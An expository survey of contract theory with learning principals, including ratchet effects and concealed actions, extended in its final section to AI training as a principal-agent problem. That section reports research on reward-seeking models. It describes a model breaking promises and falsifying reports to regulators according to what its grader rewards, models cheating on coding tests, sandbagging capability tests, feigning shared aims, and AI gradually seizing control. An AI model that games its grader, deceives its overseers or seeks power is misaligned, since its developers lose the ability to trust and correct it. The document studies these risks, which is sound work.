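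If the principal offers only fixed shares of output, the best possible regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If she can set a separate payment for each of m outcomes, no method can do better than T^(1 − 1/(m+2)). With many outcomes, regret is then almost proportional to T, as it would be if she never learned. The number of rounds she needs to make her average regret small therefore grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

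| Contracts she considers | Rounds until average regret can fall to 0.1, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 1,000 |
| Any payments, 3 outcomes | 100,000 |
| Any payments, 5 outcomes | 10 million |
| Any payments, 10 outcomes | 1 trillion |

The two benchmarks differ because the best fixed share may earn much less than the best contract. A principal who learns quickly among fixed shares could still earn less than one who considers a wider range of contracts.

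Fixed shares are easier to learn because the principal can safely err on the high side. A share slightly above the best one costs her only the extra share. She can therefore test K evenly spaced shares, one of which is at most 1/K above the best. Using that share for T rounds would cost her at most T/K, and standard methods can find it at a cost of about √(KT). The two costs are equal when K = T^(1/3), and each is then T^(2/3).

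When the principal sets a separate payment for each outcome, small changes in most directions can sharply reduce her profit. In the earlier three-action example, the best contract paid 3 for the top outcome and nothing for the middle one, and the principal earned 3.50. If she raises the payment for the top outcome by 0.01, she loses less than 0.01. If she raises the payment for the middle outcome by 0.01 instead, the agent switches to moderate work and her profit falls to about 2.50. From any contract, she can change the payments within some cone of directions without losing much profit, but she does not know which directions these are. The number of contracts she must test to be sure of finding one in this cone grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

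The proof of this limit uses an agent whose number of actions is exponential in the number of outcomes. The limit applies even if the principal faces the same type of agent every time, so varying types do not cause the difficulty. Researchers have found faster methods for a single type of agent with few actions. The limit also disappears if more costly actions always shift probability towards better outcomes and effort has diminishing returns in the sense that Rogerson assumed. Whether a monotone likelihood ratio would be enough is an open question.

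### Learning from a pilot group

A principal who deals with many agents can study a few of them before choosing a contract for everyone. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, gives the example of a music platform that tries out several royalty rates on a small group of musicians. The platform picks the share that would have earned it the most from this group. Høgsgaard proves that, to come within ε of the best share with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs a number of musicians of order

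ln(1/δ)/ε²

The new bound does not depend on how many actions the musicians have or how many outcomes are possible. Earlier bounds contained an extra term that grew with the number of actions or with the precision required. Apart from a constant factor, the platform needs no more observations to compare all possible shares than to estimate its profit from just one.

The repeated contracts above needed about 1/ε³ rounds for the same precision, or 1,000 instead of 100 when ε is 0.1, again ignoring constants. They needed more because the principal sees only one outcome under one contract each round, whereas Høgsgaard assumes that she can work out the group's average profit under any share. A real pilot study would have to be quite thorough to supply that information. The constant in the proof is also so large that the bound requires about 3 million musicians for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, though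 Høgsgaard did not try to make it small.

### Agents with mistaken beliefs

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows the consequences of its actions. Now suppose that the driver can be wrong about them. The shop owner offers a prize draw to drivers who take road C. One ticket in ten wins, but the driver thinks half of them do. He needs to expect 3.70 on average to take that road, so a prize of 7.40 is enough, and it costs her an average of 0.74 a visit. If he thought that one ticket in a hundred won, she would have to offer a prize of 370, which would cost her an average of 37 a visit.

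Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, study this problem in a Markov decision process (MDP). The principal knows the true transition probabilities and the agent's costs, while the agent plans with different probabilities. To find the cheapest contract, she uses the agent's probabilities in the incentive constraints, because they determine what it will do, and the true ones to calculate what she will pay. In small random examples, she promised larger payments to mistaken agents than to well-informed ones. The mistaken agents received less than they expected and less than the well-informed agents did, and the principal earned more.

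When the principal does not know what the agent believes, Yılmaz and colleagues give her a list of about 300 possible models and a uniform prior over them. In each episode she draws a model at random according to her current beliefs, offers the contract that would be best if that model were correct, and updates her beliefs. She can learn about the agent's model only from the actions it chooses, because the true probabilities determine where it ends up after each action.

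With three steps per episode, the principal's beliefs converged to the agent's model over 200 episodes. With one step, they sometimes settled partly on wrong models, because the agent rarely or never visited the states that would have distinguished them. When the list did not contain the agent's model, she lost less if it contained something close. Yılmaz and colleagues prove no guarantee, and the examples had only five states and three actions. They found that a small error in the estimated probabilities could sometimes cost her a lot, while a larger one did little harm. Her profit is therefore a better guide than the accuracy of her estimates to whether she has learned enough.

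### Agents that are still learning

The agent may also still be learning its own preferences. Suppose the driver has never taken road C and thinks it is worth 0.80, when it is actually worth 1.30. He refuses the first offer of 4, accepts the next one of 4.50, and discovers that he had underestimated C. But the shop owner has already concluded that he needs more than 4. If she keeps halving the range, her offers will approach 4 but never go below it, and she will overpay by about 0.30 indefinitely.

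In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) replace the strict constraints with a rule that tolerates mistakes. For each estimate of the agent's rewards, the principal adds up how far the agent's past choices fell short of the best choices under that estimate, then picks the estimate with the smallest total. If the driver refuses 4 once and later accepts 3.80 twice, the best-fitting estimate is that he needs 3.80. The owner must still make some low offers to discover this.

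This works only if the agent makes fewer mistakes as time goes on. Dogan and colleagues assume that the probability of a mistake in round t is eventually at most

k√(log 2t)/√t

for some constant k. With k = 1, that is 23 per cent in round 100 and 3 per cent in round 10,000. They show that a simple learning rule, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes experiments, satisfies this condition. The principal's regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so her average loss still tends to zero, even though the agent's experiments add to her costs.

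The two learning processes affect each other. The driver finds out what C is worth only by taking it, so the owner's payments partly determine what the driver learns. In one application from Dogan and colleagues, an electricity company pays another firm to reserve battery capacity, and neither side knows in advance how profitable each arrangement will be.

### An agent that thinks ahead

All these methods assume that the agent responds to each offer as if it were the last. But a driver who knows that the owner is halving the range can exploit this by refusing 4, then 4.50, 4.75, 4.875 and 4.9375, just as he would if C were worth nothing to him. The owner concludes that the driver needs 5 and pays it from then on.

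Honest responses would have gained him a total of 0.35 over the first five trips and 0.05 on each later one. Refusing gains him nothing on the first five trips and 1.30 on each later one, so he is ahead by the sixth. The pretence is worthwhile if he values a gain next week at more than about 63 per cent of the same gain today.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. Accepting a low offer shows the principal that she can pay less, and she never raises the offer again, so the agent refuses to protect his later income. The production units that Arrow described concealed their capacity for the same reason. This happens because the principal cannot commit to ignoring what she learns. If she could promise at the start to offer 4 every week whatever the agent did, he would have no reason to refuse it.

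Dogan and colleagues show that an agent can be paid for something it would have done anyway. In one of their examples, three actions are worth 0, 4 and 3 to the agent and 1, 8 and 2 to the principal. Both prefer the second action, so the principal can get 8 without paying anything. But if the agent always behaves as if the third action were worth 9.5, the principal has to pay 5.5 for the second action, which leaves her with 2.5. She pays because the third action would give her only 2. The agent's payoff from the second action rises from 4 to 9.5.

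To fake its rewards well, the agent has to know what each action is worth to the principal and how she sets her payments. Dogan and colleagues think this knowledge is uncommon, but they concede that the principal in their model has no way to prevent the pretence. Her regret bound still holds in a sense, but only against a benchmark in which she knows the rewards the agent is pretending to have.

Zhang and Parkes mention in a footnote that a simple rule can still teach the desired policy to an agent that is patient enough, provided the principal can afford it. The rule secures the behaviour but not a low price, as with the driver who holds out for 5 and eventually passes the shop.

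### Waiting before reacting

A principal can get a forward-looking agent to respond honestly by waiting before acting on the response. Suppose the driver values a gain next week at 90 per cent of the same gain today. If he refuses an offer of 4, he loses 0.30 immediately and gains at most 1.30 on each later trip that his refusal affects. If the owner waits 36 trips before using his answer, those gains together are worth less than 0.30 to him today, so he accepts.

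Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, build a general method on this idea. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ in each round, and no reward is larger than B. If the principal ignores each response for the next ℓ rounds, the agent will never give up more than

2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ)

in the current round to influence later ones. This amount shrinks exponentially with the delay. With B = 10, it falls below 0.1 after 9 rounds if γ = 0.5, after 73 if γ = 0.9, and after 986 if γ = 0.99. During the delay, the principal can repeat her last offer or use an arbitrary one.

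The agent may still lie when it has almost nothing to lose. If the owner offers 3.71, the driver gives up only 0.01 by refusing. The principal therefore has to treat each response as approximately honest and allow for errors when the agent is nearly indifferent.

Wu and colleagues apply this to Myerson's general problem, in which the agent has both a hidden type and a hidden action. In each round the agent draws a new type and reports one, truthfully or not. The principal sees the report and her own reward, but starts out knowing neither party's reward function. She first estimates what each type wants, using a procedure similar to halving. She then considers only rules that would make honesty best for the agent under every reward function that still fits the evidence, and chooses the one that could plausibly earn her the most.

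The principal's regret over T rounds is at most of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Regret is measured against what she would earn if she knew all the rewards and the agent cared only about the current round. This bound is consistent with the much slower rates for contracts with many outcomes, because the principal here has a finite list of actions and receives a report from the agent in every round. The constant in the bound depends on the problem and could be large.

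The method also works only if the agent is less patient than the principal. An agent that values next year's income as much as today's will wait out any delay. Impatience is plausible for a shopper dealing with a large company, but less so for a supplier that expects to keep the same customer for decades.

### Hiding what one can do

In the ratchet effect, the agent misrepresents how much it values its options, but an agent can also hide some of its options. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) mentions a software developer who hides a faster way of working while the client is planning the project. In the paper's model, the agent first decides which actions to reveal. The principal believes the list is complete and offers the contract that would be best if it were. The agent must then produce the results she expects, so that she never discovers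 the deception.

If the principal cannot verify the agent's costs, the agent can take the entire first-best surplus, meaning the value of the best action minus its cost. In the hiring example, the novice's work costs him 7 and succeeds half the time, and an employer who knew his cost would keep the whole surplus of 43. Suppose he convinces her that his cost is 50. She now thinks she must pay 100 for success, which is all that success is worth to her, so she is barely willing to hire him. He earns 50 on average and keeps 43 after his true cost. If he claims a cost of 49 instead, she keeps 1 on average and is better off hiring him than not.

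Verifying costs helps the principal, but less than one might expect. The agent must then incur any cost it claims, but it can still make an action more costly by wasting effort. The novice might show his employer that he can work half the time at a cost of 3.50, or all the time at a cost of 17, of which 10 is waste. To get him to work all the time, she has to pay 54 for success, because for any less he would prefer to work half the time. That leaves her with 23, slightly more than the 21.50 she would earn from half-time work, so she pays it. He gains 10 after all his costs, compared with nothing if he had been honest.

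Deng and Li prove that an agent can always secure at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the first-best surplus in this way. For the novice that is 15.8, which he could reach by showing a longer series of options. The principal's share can be arbitrarily small in the worst case. But if the most productive action yields at most L times as much as the least productive one (excluding doing nothing), her guaranteed share of the surplus shrinks only in proportion to 1/log L.

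Deng and Li leave out what the agent gives up to make its story believable. They treat their model as the end point of a long relationship in which the principal has inferred the agent's abilities from its behaviour. During that relationship, the novice would have to turn down many offers worth accepting, like the driver holding out for 5.

They also assume that the principal suspects nothing, but suspicion alone would not help her much. Carroll's robust contract protects an employer from actions she does not know about, but it requires her to know the true cost of at least one action. If she believes that the novice's work costs 50 and produces 50, the most it can guarantee her is zero. She would need other evidence of the work's cost, such as the price at which someone else would do it.

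## What carries over to the training of AI systems

Developers of AI systems also use rewards to shape behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be a program that tests the model's code, or another model trained to predict what people would prefer. Several economists and computer scientists compare this reward to a contract, with the developer as principal and the AI system as agent. The reward and the contract both depend only on what the principal can measure. But an AI system never agrees to its reward, and training shapes the agent's preferences, which contract theory takes as given.

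### Rewards as incomplete contracts

In principle, a contract could fix the agent's pay for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts leave gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that rewards unavoidably have gaps too, for similar reasons. Nobody can think of every situation in advance, and covering more of them takes more work. Courts cannot verify everything a contract might mention, and developers do not know how to build some of the rewards they would like. People who write contracts and developers who design rewards may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to fill it when they know more.

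Even a careful developer can therefore end up with a flawed reward. Such a reward does the most harm when it covers only part of the job, as with the worker who stopped maintaining his machine once he earned a bonus for parts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise conclude from the multitask models that training a system hard on what the developer can measure may make it worse at what she can't. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may write code that fails in every case the tests leave out.

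Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill many of them. A homeowner does not have to tell her painter not to paint over the windows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill the gaps in a reward in a similar way.

They also consider changes to the reward. An employer whose contract calls for the wrong thing usually has to pay the worker to accept a new one. Similarly, a developer might have to "buy out" a sufficiently strategic AI system's old reward, or the system might withhold information that would lead the developer to rewrite it. They call these ideas speculative.

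### No wage, no refusal and no fixed preferences

A developer doesn't need a participation constraint, because the system cannot refuse the reward. The reward is also only a number, so the developer can raise it without spending anything. This removes much of the usual cost of hidden information. In the supplier example, the manufacturer cut the high-cost order only to save on information rent, so she would have had no reason to cut it if payments had cost her nothing.

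The economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) add in *An Economy of AI Agents* that an AI system need not dislike work. The worker in the earlier examples needed a bonus because effort cost him 10. If developers can build agents without such a cost, they may not have to monitor them for laziness. But these agents may still work towards the wrong goal, since, as Hadfield and Koh write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

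In a contract problem, the agent's preferences exist before the contract and do not depend on it. The supplier's unit cost, for example, is 1 or 2 whatever the manufacturer offers. Training changes the agent itself, and several different aims can lead to the same high-scoring behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Nothing was wrong with the reward, but it could not distinguish between the two aims in the levels the agent had seen.

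The developer therefore faces an unknown type that her own reward helped produce. An employer who corrects a bad bonus can expect the worker to respond to the new one, but a trained system may keep an aim it learned in training even after the reward is removed.

It is also unclear how far AI systems have stable preferences. Hadfield and Koh cite one study that found language models' choices consistent with maximising expected utility, and another that challenged the idea that their preferences are stable. They also describe a model that, after researchers trained it to write insecure code, suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. Training on one task had changed the model's behaviour on an unrelated one, a side effect that bonus schemes do not usually have.

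Hidden information also takes an unusual form here, because a developer can read every number inside her model but usually can't tell what the numbers mean. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, list this as one of three sources of private information. The others are text that only one model in a group has seen and reasoning that a model does not reveal. They focus mainly on systems in which one model delegates work to others, where they expect both adverse selection and moral hazard.

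Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something closer to a wage. Developers would give AI systems the unintended things they want when these take few resources to provide, and withhold them from a system that acts dangerously. A developer could withhold them only if she noticed the dangerous act, so she would face an ordinary moral hazard problem.

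### Why the best reward may exaggerate

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the choice of reward as a variant of the contract problem. Developers commonly want a model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model, which already writes fluent text. They therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the probabilities of its responses change. In the contract analogy, the penalty takes the place of the agent's cost of effort. If the original model gives response y with probability p(y), the adjusted model gives it with probability proportional to

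p(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In one example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1.

| Reward for the left-leaning and neutral responses | Chance of the neutral response | User's average value |
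|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10% | 1.10 |
| 1 and 2, the user's true values | 23% | 1.23 |
| 0 and 3 | 69% | 1.69 |

Rewarding the model with the user's true values barely overcomes its original bias. Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and some limit B, the best scheme gives B to every response whose value is above a cut-off and 0 to every response below it. The cut-off equals the average value the user ends up with, which is 1.69 here when B is 3.

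The best reward may be the same for responses that the user values differently. Suppose the original model gives responses worth 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. Training with rewards of 0, 1.5 and 3, which rank the responses correctly, gives the user an average value of 1.54. Training with rewards of 0, 3 and 3 gives the user 1.76, because the response worth 2 is much easier to get from this model than the one worth 3.

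A higher limit would raise these averages further, but it would also let the model drift into incoherent text that still scores well. Fluency is the unmeasured task here, and moderate rewards protect it for the same reason that weak bonuses protect maintenance.

Wang and colleagues tested a smoother version of this scheme by steering two small language models as they generated text. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the responses at least as good as those produced with the unmodified reward in about 67 per cent of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so the share in which GPT-4 preferred the new responses may be lower. The theory assumes that the model follows the formula exactly, so it does not allow for a hidden type or an aim that the developer did not intend.

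### When preferences and abilities are both unknown

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, put those unknowns at the centre. In their model, an agent's type has four parts:

- the set of actions it can carry out
- its payoff u(a, θ) from each action a in each state of the world θ
- its beliefs about the state
- how informative a private signal about the state it will receive

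The developer has a prior over types. She knows every action any agent might take, but not which of those actions this agent can take.

The agent first reports a type. The mechanism then recommends a plan, which specifies an action for each signal the agent might receive. After seeing its signal, the agent takes any action it is capable of. If it reported type t, it receives

u(a, θ) + r(t, a, θ)

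where r is the reward, and a reward of minus infinity bans an action. The model thus combines a hidden type, information learned later and a hidden action. As with the veterans and novices, the developer has to prevent the agent from lying about its type and then disobeying.

A "report" can be any behaviour that affects how the developer later treats the system, such as a test score, an interview or a track record. A system might misreport on purpose, by failing a test of dangerous abilities or pretending to share the developer's aims. It can also misreport without intending to. If training removes only the misconduct that graders detect, the remaining misconduct will tend to be the kind they miss.

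Agents in this model can conceal an ability but cannot fake one. A system that can break into a computer may fail a hacking test on purpose, but one that can't will not pass it. The developer therefore needs an incentive constraint only for the types an agent can imitate. This limit on imitation helps a principal who wants to give more capable agents better terms, since weaker agents cannot claim them. It would not have helped the manufacturer in the supplier example, whose problem was a low-cost supplier pretending to be less efficient than it was.

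Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle holds here too, so the developer can consider only mechanisms in which agents report honestly and follow the recommended plan. As before, the proof replaces a complicated procedure with a simple one, but it also requires that any message available to a weaker agent be available to a stronger one, a condition the supplier problem did not need. If a strong agent could gain by reporting a weaker type in the simple mechanism, it could also have gained in the original procedure by sending that type's message. Without the condition, that message might not have been available to the strong agent, and the simple mechanism could create a new opportunity to lie.

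Giving rewards does not reduce the developer's payoff, and the agent cannot refuse to take part. The developer is limited mainly by what she can measure.

| What she measures exactly | What rewards can do |
|---|---|
| Neither the action nor the state | Nothing |
| The state only | Get the agent to reveal what it knows about the state, but not its preferences or abilities |
| The action only | Encourage or ban actions, but in the same way in every state |
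| Both | Achieve the first best, if rewards are unlimited |

Suppose an agent has to repair a flaw in some software. If its reward depends only on which repair it made, and not on which flaw the software had, the reward cannot favor the right repair. Bergemann and colleagues compare such coarse measures to incomplete contracts.

The formula u + r also assumes that the agent cares about the reward. An employer can assume this of a worker who is paid money, but a developer has to find out whether it is true of her system.

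### Do trained models pursue their grader's approval?

A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs affect its behaviour.

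Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents described the grader as preferring one style of code and users as preferring another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies then tend to write code in the style they associate with the grader, the model puts the grader's preferences ahead of users'. The preferences have to conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same style. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, since models often recognise such statements as a test.

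The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in reinforcement learning, without safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each version, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during training. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on some evaluations but small or uncertain on others.

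Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
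|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before this extra training. It therefore became no less honest when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, but its behaviour changed greatly when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

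Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but results were mixed for the model trained to please users. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The model's average tendency to follow the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

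These results come mostly from one training run and may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training.

The variety of training tasks may explain some of the difference between models. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind earns reward only there. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring such pressures. Training could also produce other aims close to reward-seeking, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some of these are at least as plausible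 as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

A reward-seeker is the AI system most like the agent in contract theory, because it responds to what it expects the principal to reward. This makes it easy to steer while it expects to be graded, but gives no assurance about what it will do otherwise. More training may not remove the problem, since a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader's criteria will score as well as a model with the intended aims.

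### The dispute over AI risk

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that AI might lead to catastrophe gradually. Trial and error can teach a machine to persuade a voter to support a candidate, because the result is easy to measure, but it can't so easily teach the machine to help the voter decide whether to support that candidate. Christiano feared that powerful systems would increasingly pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as profits or few complaints. Some systems might also seek influence for themselves, until people could no longer regain control.

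The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Christiano's prediction did not fit the large literature on principals and agents. He took Christiano to mean that agents' rents and principals' losses would grow so much that people would end up far worse off. Hanson thought it more plausible that both would grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. He pointed out that economists' models already assume perfectly rational agents and typically find only modest rents and losses. He also asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and argued that it is far from obvious the child would do worse with more capable ones.

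Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument and asked Christiano about it. He replied that his scenario did not require unusually large rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones and later use them to gain control. Contract models measure how much an agent gains from its job, but not what it does with the gains. An adviser who takes only a modest salary from the young monarch could still spend it raising an army.

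Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that AI agents would inevitably earn some rent. They weakened this to "could" after a reader, Wei Dai, questioned it, because hidden effort alone does not earn an agent a rent.

They also considered the danger that an AI system might find a disastrous way to achieve its goal that its designers never thought of. Most contract models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they exclude this danger from the start and cannot show that it is small. Carroll's robust contracts do allow for unknown actions, but they guarantee nothing if the agent might value one of those actions highly enough for its own sake.

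The models also rarely include a principal who is less capable than the agent. After searching the literature and consulting contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. This weakens Hanson's point about perfectly rational agents, since the principals in those models are usually perfectly rational too. His example of a young monarch is closer to the case in dispute, but it relies on intuition rather than a result from the literature.

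Carlier and Davidson doubted that new models would help much. If a modeller assumes that the principal has overlooked a catastrophic action, the catastrophe follows almost directly from that assumption, and the model does not show how likely such an oversight is. Hanson replied that real principals overlook things all the time, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even when their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions. He thought those who consider AI a special case should have to show why. That seems fair, but it does not make the existing models evidence that the risk is low.

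Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that contract theory relies on courts and other institutions that might be unable to control advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson answered that enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They added that people would soon stop using AI systems they could not hold to their agreements. This assumes that people would notice the problem in time and still be able to stop.

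A different reply is that the "contract" with an AI system stands for the developer's power to set the system's goals, not for a legal agreement, and a system needs no court to make it pursue its own goals. But this works only if training produces the goals the developer intended. The agent that learned to run to the right also pursued its goal without enforcement, but that goal was not the intended one.
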